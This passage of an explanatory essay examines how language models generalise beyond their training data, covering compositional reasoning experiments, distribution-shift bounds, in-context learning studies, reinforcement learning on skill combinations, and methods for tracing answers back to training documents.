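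The models began to solve problems with the unseen combination after further training in which only about 0.015% of the data covered it. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. It is also evidence that the model had learned something general about the operations, because a model that had memorised its training strings would have needed to see most of the new ones too. When the letters themselves came in unfamiliar orders, further training worked if the added examples were close to the test strings, but largely failed if they differed by three edits.

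### What total variation distance can predict

Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap between the training and test distributions governs success. They measure it by total variation distance, as Sloman and colleagues did for shifts relative to a learner. For a countable set of inputs, this distance equals half the sum of the differences in probability:

d(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If the loss on each example lies between 0 and B, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

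test risk ≤ training error + 2B · d(P, Q) + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. The last term covers sampling error and shrinks as n grows. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a model fixed before the examples were drawn, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover a model that learned from those examples.

The review classifier shows how loose the bound is. Its error rate was 7.5% when 90% of the reviews were short, and 17.5% when half were. The distance between the two mixtures is 0.4. With B = 1 and the last term ignored, the bound on the second error rate is

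7.5% + 2 × 0.4 = 87.5%

For the mixture with 40% short reviews, 40% long ones and 20% chilli peppers, the distance from the training mixture is

½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5

The bound then exceeds 100%, so it allows any error rate. This happens whenever the distance is one half or more, because 2B · d is then at least B, the largest possible loss. Counting the reviews by kind, however, had already shown that the error rate must be between 14% and 34%.

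The factor of 2 is unnecessary. For a loss between 0 and B, the difference in risk is at most B · d, which is a useful limit at some distances above one half. But even this tighter bound fails when the distributions don't overlap, because their distance is then 1 however similar they are. Shift–shift problems are at distance 1 from both shift–rotate problems and French poetry. All three failed conditions in the table are also at distance 1. So are two halves of a shuffled corpus without duplicates, if we treat each half as its own empirical distribution, although a model trained on one half should do well on the other.

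An upper limit on the error can't show that a model will fail, either. It only says how bad the result could be.

An appendix to the paper adds a graded measure of how new a task is:

T = α · (number of letters new to their position) + β · (number of new operations) + γ · (1 if the combination is new, otherwise 0)

The weights α, β and γ are positive. A task made of two shifts would score γ if the model had seen every other pair in training, and 2β + γ if it had seen only two rotations. This matches the intuition that the second case is further from training. The appendix then derives that the chance of success falls exponentially as T rises above a threshold. But the derivation assumes that each new element independently multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is already exponential decline. The threshold also works out at zero or less, so there is no critical level of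 novelty that a task must exceed before the decline begins.

The appendix measures how new a format is by its similarity to the nearest training prompt, and assumes a bell-shaped curve for length. These scores may be useful descriptions, but they are not the distance in the theorem, which stays at 1 even as the scores vary.

### Equal test loss, different behaviour

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) used an even simpler language to show that a model's behaviour on inputs with zero probability depends on its inductive bias. Each string in the language, such as aabb, consists of a's and b's and obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b.

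A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so no training string starts with it. A model can still satisfy the first rule, equal numbers of a's and b's, by adding bb. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on correct strings and then gave it such prompts. Its completions followed the first rule 43.7% of the time, compared with 0% for an untrained model. They also trained two other models with extra data, one with helpful examples and one with misleading ones. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

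The formula for the loss explains how this is possible. If p is the true distribution and q is the model's, the expected test loss is

Σ p(x) · (−log q(x))

A string with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, so the loss is the same whatever the model does with the impossible prompt. Reizinger and colleagues describe large language models as being in a "saturation regime", in which many different models reach the lowest possible test loss. We can't tell from test loss which of them will generalise.

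Even if almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero on the web, very rare inputs barely affect the loss. If one kind of prompt supplies a billionth of all tokens, and a model's loss on those tokens is higher by 10, its average loss rises by only 0.00000001, which no experiment would detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this type for learning from examples in a prompt. Under a standard theoretical description of the training data, a model with this ability and one that gets the answer wrong on long prompts can have almost identical losses.

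In the shift and rotate experiments, two rules fit the training data equally well, and the results show which one a model learned after a particular kind of training. They don't show that written reasoning must fail on every new combination, since a model with a different bias could have learned the other rule from the same data.

### Tasks with zero probability in training

A model's bias can also help it generalise far beyond the training distribution. Researchers have studied this with in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

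Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on prompts that listed values of an unknown function, and had it predict the value at a new point. Each function was a multiple of cos(πx), cos(2πx) or cos(3πx), never a mixture. The model's error was negligible when tested on mixtures such as cos(πx) + cos(2πx). These mixtures had zero probability density in training, so the total variation distance between the training and test distributions was 1, and the bound did not rule out complete failure. A second model, trained only on multiples of cos(πx), did worse the further the test functions were from cos(πx).

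For a simplified transformer, Kwon and colleagues proved when this works. Each task is a list of weights w, and the model must predict w · x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. As the prompts get longer, the model's prediction approaches

x · (the projection of w onto the span of the training tasks)

The span contains every task we can build by adding multiples of the training tasks. It extends far beyond their convex hull, because the multiples can be of any size or sign. Suppose some training tasks use only the first input, with weights like (1, 0), and others use only the second, with weights like (0, 1). The task (1, 1) never occurs in training, but it lies in the span, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the prediction is right. If every training task had used only the first input, the projection would turn (1, 1) into (1, 0) and the model would ignore the second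 input.

When all the training tasks come from one r-dimensional space and the test tasks from a space at an angle θ to it, the expected squared error is

r · sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the random noise in the answers. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 0 at 0°, 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°. Here, unlike in the total variation bound, the error depends on how different the new tasks are.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a sharper change. Each of their tasks also had a list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow of fixed length in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on all the others. When that angle was below about 120°, the models did well inside the training region and badly outside it, but above that they did equally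 well in every direction. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the change came at about 135°.

The 120° region that the models needed to train on covered most of the possible tasks. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, and about 78% lie within 105°, the next smaller angle in the study. But the remaining tasks were not close to the training data. Those around the opposite direction were at least 55° from any training task.

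The span does not explain this result, because even a 15° region contains ten independent directions and so spans the whole space, yet models trained on it failed elsewhere. The simplified transformer can only project, while a larger one can learn a narrower rule that suits its training tasks better. Goddard and colleagues found that, on tasks from their own region, the narrowly trained models needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, a general method for fitting linear functions. The same specialisation made them worse on tasks outside that region.

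They also compared the transformers with the best possible estimator given the training distribution. That estimator only predicts tasks inside the training region, so it can't learn tasks outside it. Models with training angles of 45° or more outperformed it on the most distant tasks. The same reasoning applies to the cosines, where an ideal learner of the training data would use only one cosine for each function. In both studies, the models generalised because they learned the training distribution imperfectly.

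Generalisation also depended on the number of different training tasks. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the training region. Models trained on more tasks from a narrow region generalised within it, and those trained on many tasks from a wide region generalised everywhere.

These results make precise the idea that varied training data helps, but only for functions whose weights we can write down. Nobody knows the equivalent of w for writing a legal letter, so we can't calculate whether it lies in the span of the tasks in a web corpus.

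### From small models to pretrained ones

Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern at every size. To test whether the pattern also holds for pretrained models, they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct on their artificial language. Both scored 100% in distribution. On new compositions, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both models failed on every one-step problem and almost every three-step one.

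This test is weak evidence of what the models learned in pretraining. The operations had arbitrary names, so the models could not have learned their meanings from web text. Fine-tuning also ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format. That could teach a model that every problem has two steps, whatever it knew before. In GenBench's terms, the shift was between fine-tuning and testing. The researchers acknowledge that their language may lack much of the variety of natural text, and that they couldn't measure the distance between real pretraining data and a question.

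Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got very different results on a similar task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five operations, such as reversing or duplicating a sequence of symbols. In each experiment, one operation appeared only in one-step problems, while the others also appeared in three-step and five-step problems. They then tested the model on problems of up to nine steps that could use all five operations.

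| Operation seen only on its own | Nine-step accuracy with written steps | Nine-step accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 87.1% | 5.5% |
| Rotate | 80.1% | 9.7% |
| Deduplicate | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Duplicate | 66.7% | 3.4% |

If the operations are equally common, about 13% of nine-step problems leave out any given one, which is far too few to explain the scores in the middle column. With written steps, the model was clearly combining an operation with others that it had never been combined with in fine-tuning.

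The studies differ in how much evidence the training data gave. Liang and colleagues used more operations and several lengths, so a rule such as "always rotate after a shift" would have failed in training. Each written step also listed the remaining operations. When they removed this list, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Their theory measures the shift at the level of single steps. A nine-step problem may be at distance 1 from all the training problems even though each of its steps is familiar. If a model makes a mistake on at most 1% of steps of each kind, the chance of at least one mistake in nine steps is at most 9%. Liang and colleagues prove a more general version:

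final risk ≤ (B · k / log 2) · (sum of the risks of the steps)

where k is the number of tokens the model writes per step. Each step must contain everything the next one needs, and the inputs to each step must resemble those in training.

The second condition is easy to break. After training only on one-step problems, the model solved 91.8% of three-step problems but only 22.3% of nine-step ones. If each step had been as reliable in the longer problems as in the shorter ones, the model would have solved about 77% of the nine-step problems (0.918³), so something about the longer problems must have been unfamiliar.

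Results from much larger models make the word "mirage" harder to defend. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open research problem in mathematics in May 2026. Nobody had found a solution before, so the model could not have copied one from its training data. It may have combined familiar steps, but people also solve many problems that way. The blogger Sean Goedecke objects that whether a model's reasoning is "real" depends on a definition of reasoning that philosophers have not agreed on. Without such a definition, the small experiments can still support the claim that accuracy falls under a stated shift for the models and data they used.

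### Counting combinations

Researchers can't list the combinations in a web corpus, but they may be able to show that most possible combinations are missing from it. *Skill-Mix* (2023) describes a test in which an evaluator picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks a model to write a text that uses all of them. The number of possible sets is

N! / (k! · (N − k)!)

which grows roughly like Nᵏ. With 1,000 skills there are about 500,000 pairs but 8 trillion sets of five. If each of 10 billion training documents demonstrated one set of five, the corpus would cover at most 0.12% of them. A model that succeeded on 10% of random sets would then have to be succeeding mostly on sets it had never seen.

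In the original test, GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. The paper presents this as a sign that the model was more than a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a system that stitches together pieces of its training text.

The conclusion depends on what counts as having seen a combination. A long document that uses 20 skills contains 15,504 different sets of five. Ten billion such documents would contain 155 trillion sets, counting repeats, so going by the count alone, the corpus could cover most of the possible combinations. The argument works best for short passages in which the skills have to appear together. A new combination can also be easy. Putting a metaphor in one sentence and a rhyme in the next may require little more than each skill alone, whereas in the letter problems each operation uses the result of the one before.

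A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), adds some control over the training data by fine-tuning models on texts that combine one to three skills. It then tests them on combinations of up to five, including skills absent from those texts. This separates generalisation to larger combinations from generalisation to new skills, though both are known to be new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

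### Reinforcement learning and new combinations

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own attempts, so it could in principle learn combinations that nobody demonstrated. Recent experiments have given conflicting results on whether training on the parts separately is enough for the model to learn to combine them.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. In one, the model made a single change to a data structure, such as inserting the number 4 into the list 1, 2, 3. In the other, it made a series of changes and gave only the final result. Training on single changes often improved performance on single changes, but brought little or no improvement on series that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on series improved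 performance on both. Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 showed the same asymmetry.

To explain it, He and colleagues prove that

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C · (error rate on single steps)

For each situation that can arise, we divide the average number of times it comes up in a whole task by its share of the training data. The coverage factor, C, is the largest of these ratios. If a nine-step task has the same mix of situations as the training data, C is 9, so a 1% error rate on single steps gives at most a 9% chance of failure. If one situation comes up once per task but in only one of every 1,000 training examples, C is at least 1,000, and the same error rate gives a bound above 100%, which is not useful.

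The coverage factor C measures degrees of novelty better than total variation distance here, because whole tasks can be new while their steps remain well covered. Like total variation distance, however, it doesn't capture how well a model handles situations that never occur in training. Any such situation makes C infinite, even if the model would handle it well.

Other studies suggest that some experience of combining skills matters. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first learned from worked examples and then practised, through reinforcement learning, on algebra problems with three to five linked parts. The practice helped a lot if the worked examples included problems with two linked parts, but brought no improvement if they included none, even though the model had all the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes a tension with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which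 reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine string operations it already knew.

A model that has practised some combinations can often extend them. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that practice on pairs of linked mathematics problems raised accuracy on chains of three, compared with practice on the original single problems. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 46.4% to 73.7%, and a 30-billion-parameter model went from 58.5% to 78.4%. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that training on combined solutions generalised better than training on isolated parts. They recommend worked examples that cover every part, followed by reinforcement learning on combinations missing from those examples.

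A longer chain can still use a familiar kind of combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) distinguishes greater length from new combinations using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The paper represents each solution as a tree showing which calculations feed into which. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers and use tree shapes that were absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

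In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often brought accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

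Together, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning extends a familiar way of combining skills more reliably than it creates a new one from isolated skills. For most of the models, we can't tell whether the pretraining data already included that way of combining skills, which would also affect how we explain Yuan and colleagues' different result. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its training data are public and researchers could search them for the combinations.

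## Tracing a model's answers back to its training data

Finding a piece of text in a public corpus such as Olmo 3's doesn't show that it affected the model's answer. Training data attribution is the study of how particular training examples affect a model. Suppose a model answers that a dropped fnurzle would "shatter on the floor". Researchers can ask whether that phrase is in the training data, whether a particular page containing it made the answer more probable, and whether the model would have answered differently without that page. The phrase is almost certainly in the data, and each page containing it may have made the answer slightly more probable, but the model would very probably give the same answer if any one page were removed.

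### Searching the corpus

Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that sorts the corpus in advance using a suffix array, which lists every position in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", with positions numbered from 0, the list is as follows.

| Text from this position to the end | Position |
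|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| aabaca | 0 |
| abaca | 1 |
| aca | 3 |
| baca | 2 |
| ca | 4 |

All the occurrences of a search term are next to each other in this list. The first four entries start with "a", for example, so "a" occurs four times. The computer finds where a term's block begins and ends by repeatedly halving the list, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. About 42 halvings are enough for the five trillion positions that the researchers indexed. Counting a term in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

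OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, uses this engine to compare a model's answers with its training data, which for OLMo 2 is 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It finds every run of words in the answer that also occurs in the data and is not part of a longer match. It keeps the runs made of the least probable combinations of tokens, about 23 for an answer of typical length, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

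In one example, OLMo wrote 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210 while solving a mathematics competition problem, and OLMoTrace found this exact calculation in the post-training data. The model may have memorised it, but a model that could do the arithmetic would probably write the same line, because the notation is standard. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer.

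A short match with the training data is weak evidence of copying, because such matches are also common in human-written text. The *Infini-gram* study compared human-written documents with the Pile's training data, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. For at least half of the tokens in the human-written documents, the six-token sequence just before the token also appeared in the training data.

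A missing match is weak evidence that the model learned nothing relevant. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a code passage first when someone had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks the match. Embedding searches can find some of the semantic duplicates that exact matching misses, but neither method shows whether a duplicate affected an answer.

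### Estimating the influence of one document

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing this for every document would require billions of training runs. Influence functions instead estimate how the answers would change if one document had slightly more weight in training.

Let J(θ) be the average training loss of a model with parameters θ. Training ideally stops at a minimum, where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the loss, so its gradient ∇J(θ) is zero. (A gradient is the list of slopes that shows how a quantity changes with each parameter.) If a document z gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a point where

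∇J(θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on that document. How far the minimum moves depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that shows how each slope of J changes as each parameter changes. For small ε,

change in θ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts the document's push on the parameters into a movement. Parameters move less in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because the other documents hold them in place. To get the effect on an answer, let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to it. Then

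influence of z on the answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

A positive value means that more weight on the document would make the answer more probable.

For a model with one parameter, we can calculate this by hand. Suppose the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)² and the training data are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is their average, 3. H is 1, and the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence of the 6 on θ is 3. Each number has a weight of 1/3, so removing the 6 should lower θ by 1/3 × 3 = 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate is wrong because removing a third of the data is a large change. With a thousand numbers, the estimate would be almost exact.

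For a language model, H is far too large to calculate. If the model has 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The best-known approximation, EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of H with a combination of much smaller tables. The formula's derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the usual mathematical repairs change what the formula estimates.

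### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions and solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 problems involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations. Scoring the whole pretraining set for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens.

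They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, many of the influential documents showed how to do a similar calculation. Documents that explained how to find a slope, in code or in a formula, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. This was usually not true of factual questions, or of control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no calculation.

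Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models used procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to solve a kind of problem, instead of retrieving stored answers. A slope question with new numbers is then new text that a model can handle with a familiar method. The finding is evidence against the view that models only repeat answers, but it suggests that they relied on methods seen in training and doesn't show that they could devise new ones.

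If the models had relied on rare documents containing the answers, the sample would have left out most of those documents and could have misled the researchers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that gave the answer to a step but were not in the top 500.

A model could also have memorised a sum from many pages at once. Calculations such as 7 − 4 = 3 appear on so many pages that giving any one of them more weight in training would barely change the model's answer, even if the model had memorised it. Low scores for individual pages therefore don't rule out memorisation. But this kind of memorisation doesn't explain why documents about slopes score highly, which is the stronger part of the evidence.

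### How accurate are the estimates?

Later methods cover more data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, which scored all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Those passages contain 160 billion tokens, less than 3% of the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3. *LoRIF* (2026) applies attribution to a 70-billion-parameter model, but covers only the 3.8 million examples used to fine-tune it.

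Researchers usually check such methods by training new models on random subsets of the data. The linear datamodeling score, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, measures how well a method predicts which subsets will raise or lower a particular output. It is a rank correlation, so a method that puts the subsets in exactly the right order scores 1.

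*MAGIC* (2025) presents a method that is nearly exact by this kind of test. It calculates how the output would change with each training example's weight by working back through the whole training run, rather than approximating the Hessian. It has to do this separately for each question, so using it for many questions takes a lot of computation. *Bergson* (2026) reports results comparable to the original results, using 400 retrained models, but these were copies of the small model GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

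Sindlinger and colleagues devised a stricter test for pretraining. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong, so the missing sentences evidently mattered. An accurate tracing method should rank those sentences highly.

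The results depended on what the researchers had removed. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed material. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best result with the largest training set was 30%. For facts, it was 26% with a model trained on Wikipedia and 35% with one trained on other public text. These figures are far above chance, since the methods searched 5 million sentences, but a sentence in the top ten for a fact was usually not its source.

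Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connected, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

Influence functions can also help to explain the earlier experiments in which models learned constructions that researchers had filtered out of their data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the sentences that made this possible. They found that removing the most influential of the remaining sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The retraining for this check took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time, even though the models were small.

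### Why repetition hides the source

Some studies found that influence functions were worse than BM25, which only counts shared words, at identifying the source of a fact, while others found the opposite. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Only the fine-tuning documents could have taught the model these facts, so the researchers knew the correct sources.

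Recall here is the share of a fact's N source documents that a method placed among its top N. When each fact had one source document, a method called TRAK had a recall of about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1, and that of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the sources. That may not happen with ordinary questions.

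Part of the problem is the loss that the methods use. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradients of the usual loss and of an alternative based on the odds are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

When p is 0.99, the first gradient is only 1% of the second. A token the model has learned to predict confidently therefore contributes very little to the gradient of the standard loss, even if that token states the fact in question. Averaging over a whole document then obscures the little signal that remains.

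In one setting, a simple method's recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00 when the researchers used the alternative loss and only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They also removed the highest-ranked documents from a separate dataset of real facts and retrained the model. The largest removal lowered accuracy by 30% when they ranked documents with the original EK-FAC method, and by 46% when they made both changes. Most of that improvement came from the alternative loss. Earlier influence rankings, including those of Ruis and colleagues, may therefore have missed documents that mattered, although nobody has repeated the Ruis study with the alternative loss.

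### Would the model have known anyway?

A document can influence an answer without being necessary for it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure necessity by comparing models that were trained with and without a document x:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

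Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly. The researchers trained 400 models on each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models therefore saw any given document and about 300 did not, so the researchers could score every document in a dataset with the same 400 models.

Suppose models trained with a certain news story predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 45%. The story's score is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. The 45% comes from what the models learned elsewhere, such as grammar and common phrases, and only the other 35 percentage points depend on the story.

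Now suppose that the dataset contains k other copies of the story, and that one copy is enough to raise accuracy to 80%. A model that lacks the first copy also lacks all the others with probability 0.75ᵏ, so the score becomes

mem(x) = 0.35 × 0.75ᵏ

The score is 0.26 with one other copy and 0.02 with ten. The models can recite the story just as well, but they don't need any single copy to do so. Among real news documents that had near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates. An unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-market notice written from a common template scored 0.04.

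The same method can measure a training document's effect on a different text. One news report about a turkey meat recall had a memorisation score of 0.21, but raised accuracy on another website's report of the same recall by only 0.036. For most test documents, no single training document had much effect. These models had about 112 million parameters and were trained on their data 60 times. Developers usually repeat web text far less often, so these models probably memorised more for their size than a typical large model does.

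To test whether a model could get a fact right without any of its sources, researchers have to remove all the sources at once. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for the Wikipedia model, which got about 660 of the facts covered by its corpus right. They removed the sentences that mentioned both things a fact connected, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model got 261 of these facts wrong but still got about 400 right. The filters probably missed some mentions, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses based on related facts. Even so, finding a sentence that states a fact does not show that the model needed that sentence to answer correctly.

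### Matching the corpus's frequencies

A model can also reflect its training data without reproducing any document. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, define distributional memorisation as the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to parts of an answer and how often those parts occur with related parts of the question in the corpus. If a phrase a from the question and a phrase b from the answer are related in meaning, the corpus gives

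P(b | a) = (number of documents containing both a and b) / (number of occurrences of a)

The researchers ranked such pairs by this value and by the model's own probability for b, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

They tested the Pythia models against counts from the Pile. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and increased with model size. It was weaker for MMLU and decreased with model size. For translation and for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it was not statistically significant. They conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for translation and reasoning. This broadly agrees with the findings of Ruis and colleagues.

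The mathematics result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. Their low correlation could reflect failure just as well as generalisation. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because words such as "Paris" and "France" often occur together partly because of a true relation between them. A model could therefore show a high correlation whether it had learned the relation or only the frequencies.

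### How much can a model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. They first trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each token chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains

64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits

and has no pattern to learn, so any reduction in the number of bits needed to describe it must come from memorisation. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By this estimate, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 of the sequences.

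With real text, a model can predict a sentence it has never seen, so the researchers compared it with a reference model trained on much more data. The number of bits the model has memorised about a text x is

memorised bits = log₂(p(x) / p_ref(x)), or 0 if this is negative

where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to x. If describing a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under study, that model has memorised 50 bits about it. A correct calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ would count as little or no memorisation if the reference model could also do the arithmetic.

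The method uses the reference model in place of the true distribution of text, which may not exist. The reference model was also trained on the smaller model's training data, so any passage that both models had memorised would wrongly count as generalisation. The method therefore probably underestimates memorisation of text that appears many times. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates carefully to limit this problem.

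"How much do language models memorize?" reports that models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, they memorised less of each passage and performed better on new text, possibly because a model without room to store every passage separately has to use patterns that many passages share. On the largest datasets, the models completed training passages word for word about as often as unseen ones, so memorisation was no longer needed to explain the matches.

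At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smaller Olmo 3 model could store about 25 billion bits, or one bit for about every 230 tokens in its pretraining data. That is too little to memorise most of the text, but enough for about 36 million of the random 64-token sequences, which is more than enough for many benchmarks. The 3.6-bit estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and it depends on what they had to memorise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter when small models had to memorise random labels.

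### What outsiders can use

Tracing methods can give different results for the same document because they measure different things. If a thousand websites carry a passage, a corpus search will find it easily and a model is more likely to recite it, but the passage's counterfactual memorisation will be close to zero. Differences between BM25 and influence functions are more serious when researchers use both to find the source of a fact, and only retraining can show which method found the documents that affected the model's answer.

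| Method | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | Whether a text occurs in the training data | The training data and an index |
| Influence functions | The estimated effect of giving a document slightly more weight | The training data and the model's parameters, to calculate gradients |
| Counterfactual memorisation | The effect of leaving a document out | The training data and many retrained models |
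| Distributional memorisation | How closely the model's probabilities follow corpus frequencies | Searchable training data and the model's probabilities |
| Memorised bits | What a model knows about a text beyond what a reference model knows | The text, both models' probabilities and a suitable reference model |

Four of the five methods require the training data, which the developers of the strongest closed models do not release. Ruis and colleagues could study Command R because several of them worked at Cohere, which had the data. Other researchers can study open models, but these may have learned the same answer from different documents than a closed model did.

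Outsiders can't reliably work out what is in a closed model's training data by testing the model. A common test is to measure the model's loss on a text and infer from a low loss that the text was in the data. Morris and colleagues predict that this test does no better than chance on an average passage for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Olmo 3's smaller model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter.

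## Which claims about generalisation can be tested

Outsiders can't search the training data of the strongest models, so they often argue from results alone. The argument from success is that if a model solved a problem, something like the problem was in its training data, so the model did not generalise. The argument from failure is that if a model got a problem wrong, the problem must have been out of distribution. Someone who accepts both can explain any result after the fact, so no result could count against their view.

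### What counts as "like"

The argument from success, that a model must have seen something like any task it solves, depends on the meaning of "like". One example is the task of flattening a nested list in Python. If "like" means word-for-word the same, researchers can check the claim by searching a public training corpus, and it will often be false. If it means "also about Python lists", the claim is true of nearly any list problem, but it doesn't show that the model had seen how to flatten a list.

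Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, a semantic duplicate must be enough for a learner to solve the test problem, so whether a text counts as one depends on the learner. A perfect reasoner could prove every theorem that follows from a page of axioms, so that page would be a semantic duplicate for all of them. A reworded copy of the problem might not count if the learner is a beginner who still couldn't solve it.

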